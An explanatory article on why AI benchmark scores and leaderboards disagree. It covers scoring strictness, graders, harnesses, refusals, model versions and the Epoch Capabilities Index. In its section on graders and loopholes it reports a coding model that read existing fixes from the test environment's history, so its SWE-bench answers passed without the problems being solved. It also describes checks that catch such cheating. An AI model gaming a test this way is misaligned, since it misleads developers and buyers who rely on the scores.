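A stricter scoring rule lowers a model's score. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that might change the wording, objects or layout.

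| Rule, for the five best models | Result |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96–98% |
| At least one success in four tries | 100% of families |
| Right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations | 85.8% of families on average |

A developer could call the same model 100%, 97% or 86% reliable, depending on how strictly it scores the same answers. The stricter figure matters most to a business that wants to automate a task, because it may not notice the occasional failure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the strict rule with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The lowest result among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was 18.6%.

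Some drop is unavoidable even for a very good model. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The 86% also doesn't measure how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. The main one was visual perception, which was involved in 73% of the wrong answers.

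### Graders and loopholes

Two testers can grade identical answers differently. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade Mythos Preview, while Artificial Analysis uses an OpenAI model to grade HLE-Diamond. The choice of grader usually has little effect when the grader only compares a reply with a stored answer. When Artificial Analysis replaced three of its graders and changed one test in August 2026, no model's index score moved by more than 2.7 points.

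A loophole in the test can distort a score much more. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench until an outside developer noticed that the test environment contained each project's full history, including later changes. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* explains that the model had read the existing fixes instead of working them out. The automatic tests marked these answers correct because the code worked.

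Outsiders can reduce the effect of cheating on scores by checking how a model reached its answer, as Artificial Analysis does on FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* also shows how often attempts that would otherwise pass break the rules. If a developer does not make the same check, it will report a higher score for a model that cheats, even if everything else is the same.

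### Refusals and failed requests

Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam and refused 9% of the questions when Artificial Analysis tested it, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's figure without tools was 57.8%. If Artificial Analysis counted every refusal as a wrong answer, Fable answered 53 of every 91 questions it didn't refuse correctly, or 58.2%, and refusals would explain the whole gap.

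But Artificial Analysis may have let Claude Opus 4.8 answer those questions instead, as it did for its Intelligence Index. Opus is somewhat weaker, so this would have lowered Fable's score by only about 1 point. Opus 4.8's own scores also differ between the two testers. Artificial Analysis put it more than 7 points below Fable, which works out to just under 46%, while Anthropic reported 49.8%. This gap of about 4 points suggests that the two testers used different questions, prompts or graders.

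Fable 5's rank also depended on how testers handled refusals. It was at or near the top when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. The first rank is more useful to customers whose software automatically falls back on Opus, and the second to those who use Fable alone.

Technical failures also lower outsiders' scores, especially just after a model launches. Epoch AI sent the same GPQA questions to open models through several hosts. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or shortened answers, and some requests ran past the ten-minute limit. GLM-4.6, a newer model, was affected noticeably more than the established Qwen3. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if it still failed after three retries. For its published scores, it normally resolves all errors first, which is more accurate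 but takes longer.

A model's score can also depend on the interface used to connect to it. Developers often offer their own interface alongside a standard one that works with many companies' models. OpenAI reported up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified with its own interface. MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a customer-service test. An outsider who used the standard interface to save time could therefore have greatly underestimated MiniMax's model.

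### A different model under the same name

Sometimes the developer and the outsider test different models, as happened with o3 and with Llama 4 Maverick. Two versions of one model can also differ in their safeguards, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos do. Anthropic's June 2026 figures, as reported by R&D World, show how much this difference can affect results.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
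| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% |

On three of the four tests, the difference is at most half a point. On Terminal-Bench it is 3.7 points, possibly because the safeguards interfered with some security-related tasks. The public can use only Fable, so an outsider who got 84% would have reproduced Anthropic's result for the public model, even if a headline said 88%.

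### A common harness or a tuned one

Independent testers must either run every model in the same harness or run each model in the software made for it. Epoch AI thinks a common harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, is usually good enough for comparing models. A tester who tunes the harness to each model can end up tuning it to the test, and the score then reflects how much effort the tester put in. A common harness is also easier to reproduce.

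A common harness can, however, understate the ability of a model that works best with particular tools. Kimi K2 Thinking's results on SWE-bench Verified, for example, differed by up to 15% between harnesses. To test how much the best systems can do, Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code, because a weak harness could hide a model's ability. This matters especially when people would take a low score as reassurance that a model cannot do something dangerous.

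A score from a tuned harness shows what users can expect only if they can use the same harness. Claude Code is on sale, so a score obtained with it describes a real product. A private harness that makes several attempts and picks the best shows what the model can achieve with enough help, but a customer who makes one request will get less. The harness also affects the price of using a model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found that the choice of harness changed pass rates by 0 to 8 points but changed tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

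When the question is only which model is better, a common harness is the better default, since the recent studies found small average differences between competent harnesses. If a developer's figure is much higher than the common-harness figure, the most informative next step is to run the model in both harnesses on the same tasks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks either keep the harness fixed or compare complete systems, so this comparison is often missing.

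### What a claim must state

Golev recommends publishing token use, waiting time and a full description of the harness with every comparison of coding models. To check a score, an outsider also needs to know:

- the exact model and release date, whether customers can use it, and which safeguards were on
- the benchmark's version, and how many of its questions the developer used
- the reasoning effort, and any limits on tokens, turns or time
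- the tools and the harness, including its version and whether the agent had internet access
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote, the best attempt or the share of tasks solved every time
- the grader, and any checks for cheating
- how many requests the model refused or failed to complete, and how the developer counted them
- the margin of error, and who ran the test.

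For example, "Opus 5.5 scores 46% on FrontierCode" could describe many different tests. A much better version is: "In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ran the public Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort on all 132 tasks of FrontierCode 2.0. It used the Stirrup harness, made three attempts at each task and averaged the scores. GPT-6 Luna, at medium effort, judged the rubrics." Even this leaves out the number of refusals, the limits on time and tokens, and the margin of error.

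## Where the leaderboards disagree with one another

Independent leaderboards also rank models differently, even when each is well run. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the Intelligence Index but outside the top 15 on Arena's text board. Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board but was behind both Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

### Nine models on five boards

The figures below date from 27 October to 22 November 2026. The text scores come from Arena, and the agent coding scores come from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks models on real coding sessions in Agent Arena. The web development scores are based on votes and come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's boards. Faisal reported the LiveBench scores, and the last column shows scores from version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

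| Model | Arena text | Arena web development | Arena agent coding | LiveBench 2.0 | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 | 1824 | 1487 | 84.9% | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Outside top 15 | 1766 | 1313 | 84.9% | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1769 | 1291 | 83.3% | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 1819 | 1380 | — | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Outside top 15 | 1764 | 1279 | — | 57 |
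| GPT-6.2 Sol | — | 1754 | 1258 | 80.3% | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | — | 1743 | 1241 | — | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 | 1765 | 1327 | 87.4% | — |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1490 | — | 1229 | 77.0% | — |

Effort settings do not always match across boards. For example, Opus 5.5 ran at high effort on Arena's text board and at max on the other Arena boards. Sources can also label the same entry differently. Arena lists Neon's text entry at xhigh effort, while IT之家 lists it at high, with a score one point higher.

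A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Each correlation here is calculated from the models that both boards include. The last four rows give ranges that cover every possible order of the models outside the text board's top 15.

| Boards | Models in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
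| Web development and agent coding | 8 | 0.90 |
| LiveBench and agent coding | 6 | 0.90 |
| Intelligence Index and agent coding | 7 | 0.88 |
| Intelligence Index and web development | 7 | 0.85 |
| Text and agent coding | 7 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Text and web development | 6 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Text and LiveBench | 5 | 0.10 to 0.36 |
| Text and Intelligence Index | 5 | −0.10 to 0.20 |

The text board differs from the other four, which largely agree even though one uses votes, one uses behaviour in agent sessions and two mostly use tests with set criteria. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would have a correlation of 0.79 or stronger, in either direction, only about one time in 20, so this agreement is probably not luck. The correlations with the text board depend on five to seven closely matched models, so they are too uncertain to show whether the true relationship is moderate or absent.

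The four boards that agree all give a lot of weight to building software or working with tools, which helps explain their agreement. They differ mainly on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus leads by 53 points on Arena's web development board and by 67 on its agent coding board, but trails by 4 on the Intelligence Index. A quarter of the index consists of scientific tests, where OpenAI's models do well, and neither Arena board has anything similar.

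### How Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near the top

The text board differed even more clearly from the others in early September. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, was second with 1505 points, two behind Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic had by then also released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Another version of the page from about the same time showed Opus 4.6 one point behind (Arena).

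Newer models were well ahead on harder work. According to IT之家, GPT-6 Astra led the web development board that week with 1797 points, followed by Fable 5.1 with 1762 and Opus 5 at max effort with 1688. Fable 5, which led the text board, was eighth with 1629, and Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten.

The weekly figures from IT之家 and its later reports show that Opus 4.6 was still taking part in battles, so its ranking did not rest only on old votes, as a retired model's does.

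| Week in 2026 | Opus 4.6 with reasoning | Votes | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 July | 1504 ± 4 | 58,968 | Fable 5, 1505 |
| 31 August–6 September | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 | Fable 5, 1507 |
| 16–22 November | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 |

Opus 4.6 gained about 25,000 votes between July and November while its score fell by one point. If the overall score is roughly an average weighted by votes, the new votes alone would put it at about 1500. It therefore performed about as well as before, even against newer models and on newer prompts. It fell to seventh place by 22 November mainly because stronger competitors had joined.

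Effort settings explain little of Opus 4.6's position on text either. In September, it scored 1505 at high effort and 1498 in its standard entry, and the gap for Opus 4.7 was similar, at 8 points. Opus 4.6 at high effort also outscored Opus 5, which scored 1493 at the same setting, and Fable 5.1, which scored 1504 even at max. Effort matters far more in Agent Arena's coding sessions, where Opus 5.5 scored 65 points higher at max than at high, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 85 points higher.

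A better explanation is that many chat prompts are too easy to separate the leading models. The top ten on the September text board were within 15 points of each other, while the top ten on web development covered 172 points. Chat tasks are also much smaller than agent coding tasks. With Fable 5.2 at max effort, the median task on Arena's November boards cost 24 cents for chat and $33.11 for agent coding. A short answer reveals little about whether a model can keep a large project on track for an hour.

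The amount of work a prompt requires seems to matter more than its subject. Opus 4.6 did even better in Arena's ranking for coding prompts on the text board, where in early September it shared first place with Opus 4.7 at 1552, one point ahead of Fable 5. Coding tasks include explaining a piece of code and writing a short function, and doing these well does not show that a model can build a complete application.

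Harder chat prompts can still separate generations of models. In late 2025, LMArena compared scores on its Expert board with those on its general one. The Claude Opus 4.5 family scored 69 points higher on expert prompts, while Google's small open Gemma models scored 48 points lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 family and its o3 and o4 reasoning models also gained, but GPT-4.5 lost 17 points. Newer models therefore tended to gain the most on harder prompts, although the comparison predates Opus 4.6.

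Easy prompts can explain why the scores were close, but not why some newer models scored clearly lower. In September, Opus 5 trailed Opus 4.6 by 12 points, and the margin of error on that difference was about 6 points. In mid-November, according to IT之家, Opus 4.8 ranked 27th with 1482 points, 21 below Opus 4.6. Voters apparently preferred Opus 4.6's answers to those of both newer models.

Those same newer models did well as agents. On 13 August, Opus 5 at high effort led Arena's list of the best agents for their cost, with a net improvement of 12.19%, and Opus 4.8 was third with 9.78%. The difference therefore probably reflects voters' taste as well as difficulty. Arena's style control adjusts for length and formatting, but not for tone or for how directly an answer deals with a request. The scores alone do not show whether voters liked Opus 4.6 for its tone or its directness.

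Voters' preferences also vary with the type of prompt. On 22 November, Fable 5.2 was eighth on the full text board but first for creative writing, with 1525 points (Arena). Carbon, which led the full board, was fourth for creative writing. Someone who wants help with a novel could reasonably choose a different model from someone who wants general advice, even if both rely only on Arena.

### Is there one general ability?

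If a single general ability, which researchers call a general factor, determined every score, leaderboards would rank models in the same order apart from chance errors. The rankings on the Intelligence Index, LiveBench and Arena's coding boards fit this pattern fairly well, but those on Arena's text board do not.

How closely leaderboards agree depends partly on how wide a range of models the comparison covers. On Epoch AI's combined index, GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023 scores about 118, GPT-5 scores 150 and Opus 4.6 scores about 156. Arena's text leaderboard ranks them in the same order, at 356th, 113th and 7th. Gaps this large raise any correlation over a long list of models, as they did in Arena's test of AutoEval.

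A reader checking a launch claim usually wants to compare models released within months of each other, and the correlation among those models can be much lower. Adding just one weak model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 32 on the Intelligence Index and 1127 on agent coding, would raise the correlation between those two boards from 0.88 to 0.92, even though the leading models' scores would stay the same.

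This is a reason to be cautious about the 98.6% correlation that Singh and colleagues reported between Arena's rankings and ArenaHard. Arena and ArenaHard also share a source of prompts, and ArenaHard's AI judge and human voters may favor similar answers, so the correlation is not evidence that votes measure the same thing as an exam.

Arena's votes agreed only weakly with its own fact-checks, and Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that adjusting for presentation brought votes closer to benchmarks. This suggests that models have at least two partly separate abilities, completing difficult work and writing short answers that people like. Both have improved over the years, so they are easy to mistake for a single ability when a comparison includes old models.

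### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI assumes a single scale of ability in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *LLM Benchmark Results*, a site that merges several public rankings, describes the index as covering 37 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent work. The models tracked by the site that have an index score have results on only 4 to 21 of those benchmarks, with a median of 8.

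A plain average would be unfair with so many gaps, because a model could get a high score by taking only easy tests. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which people answer different questions. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In its standard form, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

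A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Steepness controls how quickly the expected score rises with ability. With a steepness of 1, the scoring formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with a benchmark in place of the second competitor.

Suppose two tests each have a steepness of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Three imaginary models get these results.

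| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Plain average | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | — | 80% | 1.4 |
| B | — | 50% | 50% | 3.0 |
| C | 88% | 27% | 57.5% | 2.0 |

Model C took both tests, so its scores put them on a common scale. Its 88% on the easy test implies an ability of 2, and its 27% on the hard test then implies that the hard test has a difficulty of 3. Model B scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 3, equal to the test's difficulty. The plain average ranks the models A, C, B, and the fit reverses that order.

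Like Arena's scale, this one needs reference points, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 174 is therefore not a percentage, and a model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75.

The method's weakness is that an estimate can depend on other models' results. If C had scored 50% on the hard test instead of 27%, the estimates of the test's difficulty and B's ability would both have fallen to 2, even though nothing about B had changed. Real data has many more links between benchmarks, so one odd result matters less. But if a new model has only four results, its ability can still be hard to estimate.

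Missing results distort the estimates more when they are not missing by chance. If a developer publishes only the tests on which its model does well, the fit treats those scores as typical and overestimates the model's ability. Generous test conditions have the same effect. In the example, raising B's score from 50% to 60% with a better harness would add 0.4 to its estimated ability, nearly half of its lead over C. An index that uses developers' figures is therefore affected by these problems too, although outside results on the same model can reduce the effect.

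Like any single score, the index doesn't show that a model is better at some tasks than others. It is most useful for tracking progress over several years, because it can place old and new models on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits them all.

Epoch AI publishes an interval with each score. In one of its tables, Opus 4.6 at max effort scores 155.6, with an interval from 152.3 to 163.1, and Opus 4.7 scores 156.3, with an interval from 153.5 to 163.9. The two are practically tied. Both intervals are more than 10 points wide, although the difference between two models may be more certain than those widths suggest if the models took many of the same tests.

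*LLM Benchmark Results* takes this uncertainty into account when it combines the Epoch index with three other rankings. It gives the Epoch score this weight:

weight = 30% × (1 − width of interval / range of scores)

For an interval 10.8 points wide and scores that range over 40 points, the weight is about 22%. This weighting is a sensible way to handle imprecise scores, but averaging leaderboards adds less new evidence than it may seem to. Two of the rankings it combines, the Intelligence Index and the index from the testing company Vals AI, both included versions of Terminal-Bench, so a model that does unusually well on that test gets credit twice.

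### Checking one claim on every board

The launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 shows how these differences affect a capability claim. Anthropic presented the model as a major improvement in coding, reasoning, scientific research, cybersecurity and robotics. The headline of IT之家's *全球最强AI模型* (2026) went further, calling it the world's most powerful AI model.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Fable 5.2 18 points above Opus 4.6, while Arena's text board had Opus 4.6 one point ahead. Epoch AI's gap is almost as large as the 20 points it found between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was also a record, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months earlier. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, a rate at which a five-point gain would take about four months.

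OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Epoch AI reported the same day that the model was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Results on the other leaderboards differed.

| Board | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | Roughly level |
| Intelligence Index | 65, first | 62, second |
| Agent Arena, overall | +27.4%, first | +13.9%, seventh |
| Agent Arena, coding | 1487, first | 1313, sixth |
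| Arena web development | 1824, first | 1766, fifth |
| LiveBench 2.0 | 84.9%, joint second | 84.9%, joint second |
| Arena text | 1502, eighth | Outside top 15 |

The strongest support for the claim comes from agent work. In Agent Arena, Fable's overall net improvement was 8 percentage points higher than that of second-place Opus 5.5, and the margin of error on Fable's figure was 3 points. Fable also led the coding sessions by 107 points.

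On Task Completion, the coding signal based on users' approval, Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1346, followed by Fable with 1338 and Opus 5.5 with 1334. If the coding score is a plain average of its four signals, Fable averaged 1537 on the other three and Opus 1395, so nearly all of Fable's coding lead came from praise, steerability and reliable use of commands. Those are valuable, but a buyer who cares only about finished work has less reason to choose Fable.

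Fable is also slower and much more expensive. Its median coding task took an hour and cost $33.11, compared with 26 minutes and $8.60 for Opus 5.5, and 19 minutes and $5.53 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

On web development, Fable was five points ahead of Opus 5.5, with margins of error of ±16 and ±11, so the two were tied. Fable's score had fallen by 14 points in a week. GPT-6 Astra's score on the same board fell by 33 points, from 1797 in early September, with about 1,200 votes, to 1764 in November, with about 9,400. A model that takes first place in its launch week has often had some luck, and stronger opponents may arrive soon afterwards, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

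The claim that Fable was the best model for everything has little support. Fable was never first on the text board in November, and Gemini 4 Neon was ahead of it on LiveBench by 20 November. Mowshowitz also concluded, from early reactions and his own use, that Fable would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He recommended Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks.

How long Fable's lead lasted depends on the leaderboard. On Epoch AI's index, it had a clear lead for eight days. On the Intelligence Index, it was still first after OpenAI's launch, but its lead over the best model from any other company had fallen from six points (over Carbon) to three, which could be partly luck.

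When each board added the models also matters. According to Releasebot, Arena added Fable to its web development board on the day of the model's release and to Agent Arena two days later, but didn't add it to the text board until 19 November. GPT-6.2 Astra joined the text board that same day, two days after its own release. Someone who checked Anthropic's claim in the first week could have seen Fable leading several boards, but would have had no text score to compare with those results.

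### What no public board shows

All these rankings leave out unreleased models, even those that Arena has tested privately. The top-ranked model is therefore first only among the models that someone has submitted and the site has published, and a developer may already have a stronger one.

Public boards also reveal little about the most dangerous abilities, and a low score is not evidence that a model is safe in fields such as cybersecurity or biology. Artificial Analysis labels its entry for the new Claude model "Default Fallback", meaning that another model can answer when Fable's safeguards block a request. The score of 65 therefore reflects what an ordinary customer gets, not what Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer restrictions, could do in those fields. Developers and government institutes test such abilities under controlled conditions and may withhold details that would help an attacker.

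None of the leaderboards includes a particular company's documents, customers or software, and their tasks may be much harder or easier than the company's own. Artificial Analysis offers a tool called Optima for building a custom benchmark, which can settle a choice that the public rankings leave open, such as whether Fable's lead on long coding sessions is worth six times the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra.
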